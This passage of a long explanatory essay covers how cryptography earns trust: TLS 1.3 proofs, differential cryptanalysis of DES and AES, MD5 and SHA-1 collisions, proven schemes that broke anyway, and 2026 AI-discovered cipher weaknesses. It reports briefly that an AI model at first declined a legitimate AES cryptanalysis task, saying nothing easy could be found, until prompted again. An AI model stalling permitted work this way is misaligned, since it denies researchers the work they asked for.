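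TLS 1.3 removed RSA encryption of the secret, CBC, RC4, compression, renegotiation and export keys. Records now use only authenticated encryption, in which a single scheme provides secrecy and detects changes, with no separate padding step for an attacker to probe. The server signs the whole handshake up to that point, including the list of ciphers the browser offered, which prevents the changes that Logjam relied on. Each record needs a different number, which TLS 1.3 computes from a counter. TLS 1.2 had let programmers choose how to generate this number, and in 2016 Hanno Böck and colleagues found 184 web servers that repeated numbers.

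Theorists influenced the design of TLS 1.3 as well as checking it. In older versions, the last handshake messages used the same keys as the data that followed. The usual definition of secure key exchange requires the finished key to look random to an attacker, and the older handshake couldn't meet it because an attacker could test a candidate key on those messages. TLS 1.3 uses separate keys for the handshake and the data, which let researchers prove the two stages secure separately and combine the results. Krawczyk and Hoeteck Wee designed a handshake along with its proof, and the standard's method of deriving keys is based on that handshake.

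Other researchers used automated tools, which treat the ciphers as perfect and search for ways an attacker could intercept, replay and reroute messages. In 2015 and 2016 Cas Cremers and colleagues modeled draft 10 with a proposed feature that let a client log in after the handshake. Using their tool, Tamarin, they found that an attacker could impersonate the client by combining this feature with resumption, much as in the triple handshake attack. The designers changed what the client signs so that a signature for one connection would not be valid on another.

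The analyses missed an attack that Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron published in 2019 as Selfie. Two machines that already share a secret key can use TLS without certificates. If each machine can act as both client and server, an attacker can send the first machine's messages back to it. The first machine then completes a handshake with itself but accepts it as a handshake with the second. The proofs covered only the case where one holder of a shared key was always the client and the other always the server, which the standard didn't require. Selfie doesn't affect ordinary web browsing, and users can prevent it by giving each key a fixed client and server. The designers knowingly accepted another weakness. To save time, a returning browser may send data with its first message, and an attacker can replay that data.

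TLS 1.3's main handshake and record encryption seem to have had no published attack since 2018 comparable to the triple handshake or Lucky Thirteen. Individual libraries have had bugs, and breaking the underlying ciphers would break the protocol too, so the unnamed weaknesses announced in December 2026 could matter here. Some of the old flaws also went unexploited for longer than the eight years TLS 1.3 has been out, since SSL 3.0 was 15 years old when BEAST appeared. But far more people have examined TLS 1.3 than examined SSL in its first eight years.

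### Proofs, simplification and experience

Designers could have stopped most of the old attacks without any proof. By 2014 CBC, RC4, renegotiation and export keys all had well-known attacks against them, and a committee that knew nothing about reductions could have removed those features. A rough comparison is a TLS 1.2 server whose owner has turned off the old ciphers, allowed only authenticated encryption and added the fix for the triple handshake attack. Such servers have also held up well, although TLS 1.2 came out in 2008 without a comparable analysis. This suggests that the known attacks were stopped mostly through simplification and experience.

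But the comparison understates what theory contributed, because some of the safe options came from it. Authenticated encryption grew out of the work on combining ciphers with MACs, and the researchers who found the triple handshake attack had been building a formally verified version of TLS. Experience mainly determined when people adopted these ideas. Authenticated encryption had been available in TLS 1.2 since 2008, but only 11.4 percent of 200,000 websites supported that version in January 2013, according to a survey that AlFardan and Paterson cite.

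Formal analysis most clearly deserves credit for finding the flaw in draft 10. It involved a new feature, so there was no list of past attacks on that feature, and Tamarin found the flaw before anyone depended on the protocol. The simplification also made the proofs easier, because each option a protocol supports adds combinations that a proof must cover. Older proofs had stayed manageable by leaving out features such as resumption, which attackers then used.

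## DES, AES and hash functions: trusted through public attack instead of proof

The security proofs for TLS 1.3 assume that its primitives are secure. The protocol encrypts data with the block cipher AES or the stream cipher ChaCha20, and derives keys with hash functions from the SHA-2 family. Nobody has proved that breaking any of these is as hard as factoring or any other standard problem. Nearly all encrypted internet traffic relies on them, so they are the best counterexample to the claim that a system under attack must be proved secure before anyone can trust it.

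In the 1980s Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, and then Luby and Rackoff, showed how to build a block cipher whose security follows from a hardness assumption. When the assumption is one like the hardness of factoring, though, these ciphers are far too slow for ordinary traffic because they need arithmetic on large numbers for every few bits of output. People trust AES and SHA-2 without such a proof because skilled cryptanalysts have attacked them in public for 25 years and have not come close to breaking them.

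### Rounds and S-boxes

IBM designed DES, the Data Encryption Standard, in the early 1970s, and the American government adopted it in 1977. It encrypts a 64-bit block under a 56-bit key by repeating a simple step, called a round, 16 times. Each round works on the two halves of the block:

1. It expands one half from 32 bits to 48 by repeating some of them, and XORs the result with 48 bits of the key.
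2. It passes these bits, six at a time, through eight S-boxes, which are fixed tables that replace six bits with four.
3. It rearranges the 32 output bits, so that each S-box affects several S-boxes in the next round.
4. It XORs the result into the other half, and the halves trade places.

Only the S-boxes are nonlinear. Without them, an attacker could find the key by solving linear equations, as with a shift register on its own.

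### Following a difference through the cipher

In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a general method of attacking such ciphers. The attacker encrypts pairs of plaintexts that differ in a chosen way and follows the difference from round to round. XORing with the key doesn't change the difference, because (x ⊕ k) ⊕ (x′ ⊕ k) = x ⊕ x′. Only the S-boxes make its path uncertain, and for a given input difference they produce some output differences more often than others.

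The first row of DES's first S-box replaces the numbers 0 to 15 with 14, 4, 13, 1, 2, 15, 11, 8, 3, 10, 6, 12, 5, 9, 0 and 7. Eight pairs of inputs have an XOR difference of 11 (1011 in binary):

| Inputs | Outputs | Output difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 11 | 14 and 12 | 2 |
| 1 and 10 | 4 and 6 | 2 |
| 2 and 9 | 13 and 10 | 7 |
| 3 and 8 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 4 and 15 | 2 and 7 | 5 |
| 5 and 14 | 15 and 0 | 15 |
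| 6 and 13 | 11 and 9 | 2 |
| 7 and 12 | 8 and 5 | 13 |

An attacker who doesn't know the key can predict that an input difference of 11 will produce an output difference of 2 half the time. The rarer output differences reveal key bits. Suppose a toy cipher XORs its input with a secret k, looks up the result in this row, and XORs the output with another secret. The attacker encrypts 7 and 12, which differ by 11, and the ciphertexts differ by 7. Among row inputs that differ by 11, only 2 and 9 produce that output difference, so 7 ⊕ k is 2 or 9, and k is 5 or 14. Encrypting a pair with a different input difference will usually show which value is correct.

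For a full cipher, the attacker looks for a trail, a sequence of likely differences from one round to the next, and multiplies their probabilities. The best trail Biham and Shamir found for DES succeeds about once in 234 tries for every two rounds. They could break an eight-round version in a few minutes on a personal computer. The attack on all 16 rounds uses a trail with a probability of about 2^−47, so it needs about 2^47 chosen plaintexts, or a petabyte of data. In theory this is faster than trying all the keys, but no real attacker could get a victim to encrypt that much chosen text.

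### What IBM's designers knew

Biham and Shamir noticed that DES resisted their attack suspiciously well, and that even small changes to its S-boxes made it much weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained that the team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had chosen the S-boxes to resist it. One of their rules was that inputs differing in a single bit must give outputs differing in at least two. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the rules secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack.

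The NSA weakened DES by influencing the length of its key, not by planting a flaw in the S-boxes, as critics had suspected for years. A Senate committee found in 1978 that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough. Diffie and Hellman had warned in 1977 that a $20 million machine could find a 56-bit key in about a day. Volunteers pooling their computers found one in 1997, and a year later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, did it in 56 hours with a machine that cost under $250,000. The structure of DES remained in use in Triple DES, which applies the cipher three times with different keys and was approved for encrypting new data until the end of 2023.

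IBM's designers had apparently not known about linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993. The attack looks for XORs of plaintext, ciphertext and key bits that equal 0 slightly more or less than half the time. It needs about 2^43 known plaintexts to break DES, whose S-boxes are weaker against it than they could have been.

### AES and the wide-trail strategy

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a public competition in 1997 to replace DES. Entrants had to publish their designs and explain their choices, and they had an incentive to attack each other's designs. Cryptographers found an attack on one entry, Deutsche Telekom's Magenta, during the conference where its designers presented it. In 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and published it as AES the next year.

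AES arranges a 128-bit block as a 4-by-4 square of bytes. Each round replaces every byte using an S-box, shifts the rows so that the bytes of each column go to four different columns, mixes each column, and XORs in key material. AES uses 10 rounds with a 128-bit key.

Daemen and Rijmen's approach, which they called the wide-trail strategy, forces every differential trail to pass through many S-boxes. The column mixing guarantees that if any bytes of a column differ, at least five differ in total, counting the column before and after mixing. Suppose a trail begins with one differing byte. Mixing spreads the difference to four bytes, the row shift sends these to separate columns, and the next mixing spreads them to all 16. The mixing after that can reduce the difference to no fewer than four bytes. This trail therefore involves at least 1 + 4 + 16 + 4 = 25 S-boxes over four rounds, and Daemen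 and Rijmen proved that no four-round trail involves fewer.

Each S-box passes on a particular difference with probability at most 1/64, so a four-round trail has probability at most (1/64)^25, or 2^−150, if the rounds behave independently. Only 2^127 pairs of blocks have any given difference, so probably none of them follows the trail.

This is a real proof, but it only bounds single trails of this kind and, similarly, those used in linear cryptanalysis. When the designers published Rijndael, they included an attack on six rounds that doesn't use such trails. The attacker obtains encryptions of 256 plaintexts that are identical except for one byte, which takes every possible value. After three rounds, the XOR of all 256 results is zero in every byte, so the attacker can test guesses about later key material. The bound also assumes that both plaintexts are encrypted under the same key. In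 2009 Alex Biryukov and Dmitry Khovratovich found attacks on all the rounds of AES with longer keys, but these require encryptions under several keys with known relations between them. Sensible protocols never produce such keys, though WEP did produce related keys for RC4.

In 2011, Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger published the best-known single-key attack on full AES-128. It takes about 2^126 steps instead of the 2^128 needed to try every key. At a billion billion steps a second, that would take nearly three trillion years instead of about eleven trillion.

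Public review of AES missed a practical weakness in software that uses table lookups. During the competition, NIST accepted that these lookups were safe from timing attacks. In 2005 Daniel Bernstein recovered an AES key from a server by measuring how long it took to reply. His attack worked because lookups are faster when the processor has recently used that part of the table. Many modern processors have built-in AES instructions that avoid the problem.

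### MD5 and SHA-1

The hash functions MD5 (by Ron Rivest, 1991) and SHA-1 (by the NSA, 1995) also repeat simple steps, and both failed. A hash function fails if someone can find a collision, two inputs with the same fingerprint. A digital signature covers only the fingerprint, so a signature on one input is also valid for the other. With an n-bit fingerprint, anyone can expect a collision after about 2^(n/2) tries, which is 2^64 for MD5 and 2^80 for SHA-1.

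Differential attacks can do much better. The attacker looks for a trail that begins with two different messages and ends with no difference. A hash function has no secret key, so the attacker can compute every step and choose message bits that force the first part of the trail to succeed, leaving only the later steps to chance. This helps explain why differential attacks broke MD5 and SHA-1 but barely weakened DES.

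In 1996 Hans Dobbertin found a collision in MD5's core, though only from a starting value that the real function doesn't use, and advised people to switch to another hash function. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found collisions in MD5 itself. Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger then found a way to make two files collide even when they began with different, meaningful content. In 2008 Stevens and six others used this method against a company that still signed web certificates with MD5. They bought an ordinary certificate whose MD5 hash matched that of a second one they had prepared. The second certificate let them vouch for any website, and browsers accepted it. The computation ran on about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles.

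Microsoft also still used MD5 in part of its licensing system. In 2012 researchers discovered Flame, an espionage program that spread by posing as a Windows update with a forged Microsoft signature. Stevens examined the forgery and found an unpublished variant of the collision attack, so Flame's makers had done their own cryptanalysis in secret.

SHA-1 lasted longer. In 2005, Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu showed how to find a collision in about 2^69 steps, which was still too many to carry out. In 2017, Stevens and researchers at Google used about 2^63 steps to produce two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint.

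| Primitive | Early public warning | First public break in practice | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 1977, estimated cost of a key search | 1997, key search | 20 |
| MD5 | 1996, collision in its core | 2004, full collision | 8 |
| SHA-1 | 2005, attack in theory | 2017, full collision | 12 |

Ciphers and hash functions built from rounds tend to fail gradually, because cryptanalysts usually break shortened versions first and then extend the attack or reduce the computation it needs. The victims of the forged certificate of 2008 had 12 years to act on Dobbertin's advice and did not. The knapsack cipher's users would have had much less notice.

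Such warnings can also be false alarms. After 2005 many people feared that SHA-2, the NSA's 2001 design, would be broken next, and NIST held a competition for a successor, SHA-3. By 2024 the best practical collision attack on SHA-256, the most common version of SHA-2, still covered only 31 of its 64 steps.

### What an AI model found in AES

These margins reflect the skill of the people who have tried to break the ciphers, and in 2026 the attackers improved abruptly. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two main attacks by the AI model Claude Mythos Preview, one on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and one on seven of AES-128's ten rounds.

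The AES result improves a method from 2013. The attacker computes in advance a large table of patterns that the middle rounds can produce, then guesses the key bytes needed to work inward from the ends and looks for a match. The 2013 version required guessing nine key bytes. The model found a fingerprint of each pattern that does not depend on one of these bytes, which cuts the number of guesses by a factor of 256. Together with other improvements, this made the attack 200 to 800 times faster.

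But the attacker still needs the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen blocks, which would take more than a trillion years on a device encrypting a trillion blocks a second. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that when the attack gives up some speed to use less data, its overall complexity falls only from 2^99 to about 2^96.3. Researchers first attacked seven rounds in 2000, and the model did not extend the attack to an eighth.

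The model did far more damage to LEA, a cipher for small devices with less history. The best previously known attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts. The model's attack needs fewer than 2^30 plaintexts and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Two Claude models also broke the complete version of SpoC, an authenticated encryption scheme that never became a standard, with two queries.

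That pattern is encouraging for AES. If decades of public attack were a poor test of a cipher's strength, a new kind of attacker should have made easy gains against the most studied cipher too. But the evidence is thin, because Anthropic reported its successes and not everything it tried, and the AES work was one project that took about a week of the model's time and $100,000. The model at first declined the task on the grounds that there was nothing easy to find, and the researcher had to prompt it to continue.

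Checking the results took longer than finding them. Anyone can test the LEA attack by running it, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the AES attack. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *some notes about anthropics new results*, considers this kind of checking the new bottleneck. He expects ciphers like AES to hold up well because their designers deliberately made them messy. He worries more about public-key schemes, because they need a neat mathematical structure with a hidden way to reverse the computation, and too few people have studied the handful of structures in use.

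### Findings that outsiders cannot check

Events in December seem to support his view. Anthropic and OpenAI announced mathematical weaknesses in the internet's cryptography without naming any algorithm, and said they would not disclose their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. Apart from the British official's confirmation, the public has almost no outside evidence about the weaknesses.

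The weaknesses are probably not in AES or SHA-2, because the companies and the government recommend moving to the post-quantum standards. Those standards replace public-key encryption and signatures, so adopting them would not fix a broken block cipher.

The NSA told operators to look for several methods it doesn't approve, including the common 256-bit elliptic curves, which do the job of Diffie–Hellman or RSA with much shorter keys. It still allowed larger curves and RSA as stopgaps. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), Valsorda goes further and concludes that the 256-bit curves are broken or much weaker than people thought. Steven Bellovin reads the advice similarly in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). Hurst is less sure in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026), because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified those larger curves and RSA with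 at least 3,072 bits. Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256, one of the 256-bit curves, was broken. This supports Valsorda, but Schneier warned that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than other people do.

If Valsorda is right, the new attackers did the most damage to a clean mathematical problem of the kind that security proofs rely on, and very little to a cipher with no such proof. That would be a reason not to treat proof and public attack as competing grounds for trust, since the hardness assumption in a proof must also withstand public attack before it can be trusted.

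IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis secret, which protected DES but left everyone else to design ciphers without knowing about a powerful attack. The Japanese company NTT published one such cipher, FEAL, in 1987, and once the attack was public, Biham and Shamir needed only a few thousand chosen plaintexts to break its eight-round version. In 1995 the NSA replaced the hash function SHA-0 with a slightly altered version, SHA-1, and didn't explain the change. Users got the repair immediately without learning what the flaw was, and French researchers worked it out three years later.

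The December advice resembles that middle way. There is a good case for it, because publishing a working attack on a method that protects much of the internet could expose people who can't switch quickly. The companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. Matishak and Martin report that the US government's existing deadlines for its most important systems are 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for signatures. Nobody outside knows whether the attack will leave that much time.

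Secrecy weakens the evidence for other ciphers, because trust through public attack depends on hearing about successful attacks. If a team that breaks weak ciphers half the time fails to break one, as with Schneier's client, the odds that the cipher is sound double. But if the team published only one in five of its successes, there would be no published break for nine in ten of the weak ciphers it attacked, so the lack of one would raise those odds by only about a ninth.

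Even fewer findings may become public. The NSA is weighing sweeping restrictions on AI companies' cryptography research, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), and The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* lists security clearances among the possible rules. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the agency also wants to see any findings first and that, as he understands it, the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy. He argues that independent cryptographers should be briefed and free to talk. That seems right at least for negative results. A laboratory that spent heavily on attacking AES and failed could publish the failure without helping attackers, provided it committed beforehand to reporting whether it had succeeded.

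NIST (2026) has told cryptographers to revise their projections in light of the new tools. For block ciphers and hash functions, designers can respond by adding rounds, which reduces speed modestly. In 2019 Jean-Philippe Aumasson argued that designers had been adding too many rounds, and that ChaCha, for example, needed only eight of its 20. His argument was reasonable given the attacks at the time, but it depended on attackers continuing to improve slowly. LEA's users were safe in July 2026 because its designers had chosen 24 rounds rather than 13.

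## Schemes that had security proofs and were broken anyway

AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, so every program that uses it needs a mode of operation, a rule for encrypting longer messages block by block. Cryptographers can prove that a mode is secure if the block cipher it uses is secure. These proofs often include a numerical bound, and in one well-known case the bound predicted quite accurately when the scheme would fail. Other schemes with proofs broke without any such warning.

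### What a bound tells the user

Take CBC, the mode that SSL and older versions of TLS used, and suppose the block cipher is ideal, so that every new input gives an unpredictable output. CBC then reveals nothing until the cipher receives the same input twice. After q blocks there are about q²/2 pairs of inputs, and each pair matches with a probability of about 1/2^n, where n is the block size in bits. An attacker's chance of learning anything is therefore at most about

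q²/2^(n+1)

plus whatever chance the attacker has of telling the real cipher from an ideal one.

For a cipher with 64-bit blocks, such as Triple DES, this bound reaches 2^64/2^65, or 1/2, after 2^32 blocks, which is 34 gigabytes. For AES, with 128-bit blocks, the same number of blocks gives 2^64/2^129, or 2^−65, and reaching 1/2 would take about 300 billion gigabytes. The bound doesn't depend on key length, so the longer key of Triple DES doesn't lower it. To keep the bound below one in a million, a user of a cipher with 64-bit blocks has to change the key after about 47 megabytes.

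A repeated input shows up as two equal ciphertext blocks, Cᵢ = Cⱼ. The inputs were Pᵢ ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁ and Pⱼ ⊕ Cⱼ₋₁, so

Pᵢ ⊕ Pⱼ = Cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ Cⱼ₋₁

An eavesdropper can see everything on the right. If one of the plaintext blocks is a known part of a web request and the other is part of a login cookie, the eavesdropper can compute the cookie.

Bhargavan and Leurent (2016), in *On the Practical (In-)Security of 64-bit Block Ciphers*, used matching ciphertext blocks to attack web connections that used Triple DES. They had to capture about 785 gigabytes, which took 19 to 38 hours. That much traffic should contain about 260 matching pairs. They needed so many because, in most pairs, the attacker already knows the text behind both blocks. On their website, *Sweet32*, they estimated that one to two percent of browser connections still used Triple DES, and noted that OpenVPN, a popular program for private networks,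 used another 64-bit cipher by default.

Cryptographers had known about the danger for many years, but people dismissed it because the attack leaks only a few bits per gigabyte. The bound in the proof correctly marked where the danger began, and anyone who had read it could have changed keys in time.

The proofs for the schemes in this table gave their users no such number to watch.

| Scheme | Proof published | Break published | What was wrong |
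|---|---|---|---|
| SSH, a repaired variant | 2002 | 2009 | the model left out how the receiver handles packet lengths |
| OCB2 | 2004 | 2018 | the proof contained an error |
| WPA2 handshake | 2005 | 2017 | the model left out when devices install a key |
| Bluetooth pairing | 2009 | 2018 | the proof covered a slightly different protocol |
| SIKE | 2011 | 2022 | the hardness assumption was false |

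### OCB2's proof

OCB2 is a very fast mode for authenticated encryption. Phillip Rogaway published it in 2004 with a security proof, and it became part of an international standard in 2009.

OCB2 encrypts a number that changes with each message to get a secret mask, L. It multiplies the mask by 2, 4, 8 and so on for successive blocks, using an arithmetic in which addition is XOR, so that 6L = 2L ⊕ 4L. It then uses the block cipher E in three ways:

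- A block M before the last one, in position i, becomes E(M ⊕ 2^i L) ⊕ 2^i L.
- For the last block, in position m, OCB2 computes a pad, E(len ⊕ 2^m L), where len is the block's length, and XORs the pad with the block.
- The tag is E(S ⊕ 3 × 2^m L), where S is the XOR of all the plaintext blocks.

In 2018 Inoue and Minematsu (2018), in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, showed how to forge a message after seeing one encryption. The simplest version takes four steps:

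1. The attacker gets the sender to encrypt two full blocks. The first is equal to len, and the second is any known block M₂. The ciphertext is C₁ = E(len ⊕ 2L) ⊕ 2L and C₂ = M₂ ⊕ E(len ⊕ 4L).
2. The attacker sends the receiver a message of one block, C₁ ⊕ len, with the tag M₂ ⊕ C₂.
3. The receiver treats that block as the last one and computes the pad E(len ⊕ 2L), which equals C₁ ⊕ 2L. XORing it with the block gives the plaintext len ⊕ 2L.
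4. The receiver computes the tag for this plaintext, E(len ⊕ 2L ⊕ 6L). Since 2L ⊕ 6L = 4L, this is E(len ⊕ 4L), which equals M₂ ⊕ C₂. The receiver accepts the forgery.

OCB2's security proof combined two correct results incorrectly. Rogaway had proved that the masked block cipher is secure as long as nobody uses the same mask both with the final XOR and without it. An honest sender never does this, but a receiver does when an attacker shortens a message, because an earlier block position becomes the last one. OCB2's proof relied on the theorem without ruling out this case.

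Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found the error in OCB2's security proof while rereading it for teaching. They first tried to repair the proof because they believed the design was sound. About two weeks after they published, Bertram Poettering broke the mode's secrecy as well. Within days, *Plaintext Recovery Attack of OCB2* (Iwata, 2018) showed how to decrypt whole messages. Bernstein (2018) called the story "terrifying", understandably, since experts had trusted the standard for 14 years.

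An error in a proof doesn't always mean that the scheme is weak. RSA-OAEP survived the gap in its proof. In 2012, Tetsu Iwata and colleagues found a mistake in the proof for GCM, the mode that TLS most often uses with AES, but proved it secure anyway, with a somewhat weaker bound. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) traced the attacks on OCB2 to the violated restriction on masks. Small changes to how OCB2 handles the last block were enough to repair it and allow a new proof. OCB1 and OCB3, the versions before and after it, never had the flaw.

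### What the models left out

SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to remote computers, begins each packet with a 32-bit length field, which it encrypts to hide where packets start. The receiver therefore has to decrypt the length and act on it before enough data has arrived to check the MAC.

In 2009, Albrecht, Paterson and Watson showed in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* how to decrypt parts of SSH messages. The attacker takes an intercepted ciphertext block and sends it as the start of a new packet. The receiver decrypts it, reads the first 32 bits as a length, and waits for that much data. The attacker then sends one block after another until the receiver reports a bad MAC. The number of blocks reveals the 32 bits, and XORing them with the first 32 bits of two ciphertext blocks the attacker has already seen gives the first 32 bits of the intercepted block's original plaintext.

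OpenSSH, which accounted for over 80 percent of SSH installations, made this harder by rejecting lengths above 2^18 bytes and lengths that didn't fit a whole number of blocks. A random 32-bit number passes the first check about once in 2^14 times and both checks about once in 2^18. The two checks failed in visibly different ways, so an attacker could learn 14 bits when the first check passed and all 32 when both did. Each attempt ended the connection, so the attack mainly threatened programs that reconnect automatically and send the same password again.

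Mihir Bellare and colleagues had analyzed SSH in 2002, found a theoretical weakness in the standard, and proved that any of several small changes would remove it. The 2009 attack also worked against one of these proved variants. In the 2002 model, the attacker submits a ciphertext and learns only whether the receiver accepts it. Real receivers also waited for an amount of data that depended on the secret contents, and failed in more than one way. Paterson and Watson (2010), in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, included both behaviors in a new model and proved that SSH is secure in it with counter mode, which turns the block cipher into a stream cipher.

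The WPA2 handshake for Wi-Fi failed in a similar way. A laptop and an access point exchange four messages to agree on a session key. The laptop installs the key after the third message and sends the fourth. If the fourth gets lost, the access point sends the third again. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack in which the attacker blocks the fourth message. When the third message arrives again, the laptop reinstalls the key it is already using and resets its packet counter. WPA2 computes each packet's keystream from the key and the counter, so the keystream repeats, as it did with the Soviet pads.

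Changhua He and colleagues proved in 2005 that the handshake keeps the key secret and lets each side verify the other's identity. Both properties still hold during the attack, but their model didn't include the moment when a device starts using the key. Manufacturers fixed the problem by preventing devices from reinstalling a key, and patched devices could still communicate with unpatched ones.

Bluetooth's pairing protocol differed in one detail from the version that had been proved secure. To pair, two devices run Diffie–Hellman on an elliptic curve, where each public key is a point (x, y). Both devices then show a six-digit number, and the owner checks that they match. Koblitz and Menezes recount how Biham and Neumann broke this in 2018. The number depended only on the x coordinates, so an attacker between the devices could change both y coordinates to 0 without changing the number. Each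 device multiplies the point it receives by its own secret number. If the secret number is even, the result is the curve's version of zero, which many programs turn into a key of 0. Each secret number is even half the time, so in a quarter of cases both devices have the key 0, which the attacker knows.

Yehuda Lindell, Katz's co-author on the standard textbook, had published a "rigorous proof of security" for this pairing method in 2009. In his version, the six digits depended on both coordinates of each point, and the owner would have noticed the attack in all but about one case in a million. A proof checker would have rejected the faulty step in OCB2's proof but accepted Lindell's proof, because it was correct for the protocol he wrote down.

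### SIKE and HAWK

SIKE was a candidate in NIST's competition for encryption that quantum computers can't break. Its secret was a map, called an isogeny, from one elliptic curve to another. Finding such a map from the two curves alone still seems very hard. But SIKE's users also had to publish where the map sends certain known points, because the other side needed this information to compute the same key. So the proof had to assume that the map is hard to find even with this information.

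People trusted SIKE, like the knapsack cipher, because a general problem was hard, but the scheme relied on an easier special form of that problem. In 2017 Christophe Petit used the points that the scheme publishes to break variants with unusual parameters. In July 2022, a few weeks after NIST advanced SIKE to a fourth round, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used the points to break SIKE itself. A theorem from 1997 let them test guesses about the secret map one small step at a time. Anthropic notes that the complete break took an hour on a laptop. In eleven years of public study, researchers had found almost no sign that this was possible. The reduction in SIKE's proof was correct but is now worthless. No small repair could save the scheme, because it can't work without the published points.

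HAWK's failure in July 2026 was much milder. HAWK is a signature scheme whose designers had reduced forgery to a lattice problem that they introduced with the scheme. Earlier work had proved that finding a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would make an attack possible. Claude Mythos Preview found one after 60 hours of work, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not a lattice specialist. This cut the estimated number of steps needed to recover the smallest keys from 2^64 to 2^38. For the two larger sizes, The Hacker News (2026) reports that the estimates fell from 2^150 to 2^108 and from 2^288 to 2^182, which are still far too many steps to carry out.

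The attack takes exponential time, so HAWK's assumption could still be true in the form theorists usually state, which rules out only polynomial-time methods. But users rely on particular key sizes, and those had lost much of their security margin. Doubling the key sizes would have restored the margin but removed much of HAWK's advantage, which was its small keys. According to the newsletter qtonicquantum, the designers withdrew HAWK 17 hours after the public announcement, although they had known about the attack since June.

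### The quantum algorithm for structured lattices

The announcement of 30 November 2026 concerned schemes that people already use. NIST's encryption standard ML-KEM saves space by arranging equations like those in Regev's scheme in blocks of 256, in which the first equation determines the rest. This gives its lattices an algebraic structure that random lattices lack.

Ajtai-style proofs cover such schemes, but they assume that short vectors are hard to find in the worst structured lattices, which is a stronger assumption than the one for lattices in general. Several people had objected to relying on it. In June 2026, Daniel Bernstein, who designed a rival scheme, argued on the cr.yp.to blog that no expert would now base security on ideal lattices, the simplest structured kind, although the best-known proof for such schemes relies on them.

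Anthropic's algorithm, which needs a quantum computer, exploits the structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers who had seen the results two weeks earlier, gives its running time as roughly

n^(poly(k) × log n)

where n is the size of a block and k is the number of blocks. For a fixed k this grows far more slowly than an exponential. Ignoring constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise n^(log n) only from 2^64 to 2^81, while an exponential cost would be squared.

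But the constants and the dependence on k matter a great deal. ML-KEM keeps n at 256 and increases security by raising k. CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version, so the new algorithm is vastly slower than previously known attacks, which are themselves impractical. Ryan (2026) likewise notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the standards' block sizes are far smaller than those at which the algorithm has an advantage.

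Before the paper came out, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that the structured problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". He recalled asking, when NIST chose these schemes, "why dance on the ledge?" After seeing the paper, he wrote in an update, quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve the dependence on k. On 3 December NIST said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

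Both reactions are reasonable. The assumption that structured lattices are about as hard as random ones now looks false for quantum attackers and very large blocks, and CIRG expects the attack to improve, so proofs built on that assumption are less reassuring than they were in October. But ML-KEM's designers chose its key sizes by estimating how much computation the best attacks need, not from the reduction, and those estimates haven't changed. CIRG recommends continuing the move to the new standards, choosing the highest security level an application can support, and combining schemes based on different mathematics. It also considers Anthropic's failure to improve any attack on unstructured lattices meaningful evidence for their security.

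Other assumptions were refuted that autumn, with even less practical effect. In October an AI-generated proof refuted two standard hypotheses about the running times of the 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths problems, but it lowered the exponents only from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. The same month OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that a basic problem in logic takes exponential time. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm is no better than trying every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store.

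### The dispute over provable security

Koblitz and Menezes (2004), in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, argue that the theorem-proof style has limited relevance to cryptography and often leads to papers that are "confusing and misleading". They prefer to call a security proof an argument, because outsiders take "proof" to mean certainty and don't expect to be able to question it. Menezes (2012), in *Another Look at Provable Security*, lists three features that make proofs hard to interpret.

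A security proof can fail to rule out practical attacks if its reduction is loose, like the one for RSA-OAEP. Suppose a proof turns any attack that takes 2^80 steps into a program that factors a 2,048-bit number in 2^140 steps. Known methods factor such numbers in roughly 2^112 steps, so the program would be slower than they are, and the proof doesn't rule out the attack. Designers can compensate with longer keys, but they often cite the theorem and keep the short ones.

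A security proof can also rest on a contrived assumption. If a designer invents a new problem to make a proof work, few people have tried to solve it, and assuming that it is hard can come close to assuming that the scheme is secure. HAWK's assumption was open to this objection. SIKE's was too at first, though many people had studied it by 2022.

The third is a definition with only one user. Suppose a million people (about 2^20) each have their own 80-bit MAC key, and an attacker can see everyone's tag for the same message. The attacker can check each guess at a key against all the tags at once, and so expects to find somebody's key after about 2^60 guesses instead of 2^80. Under a definition that covers only one key at a time, this doesn't count as a better attack.

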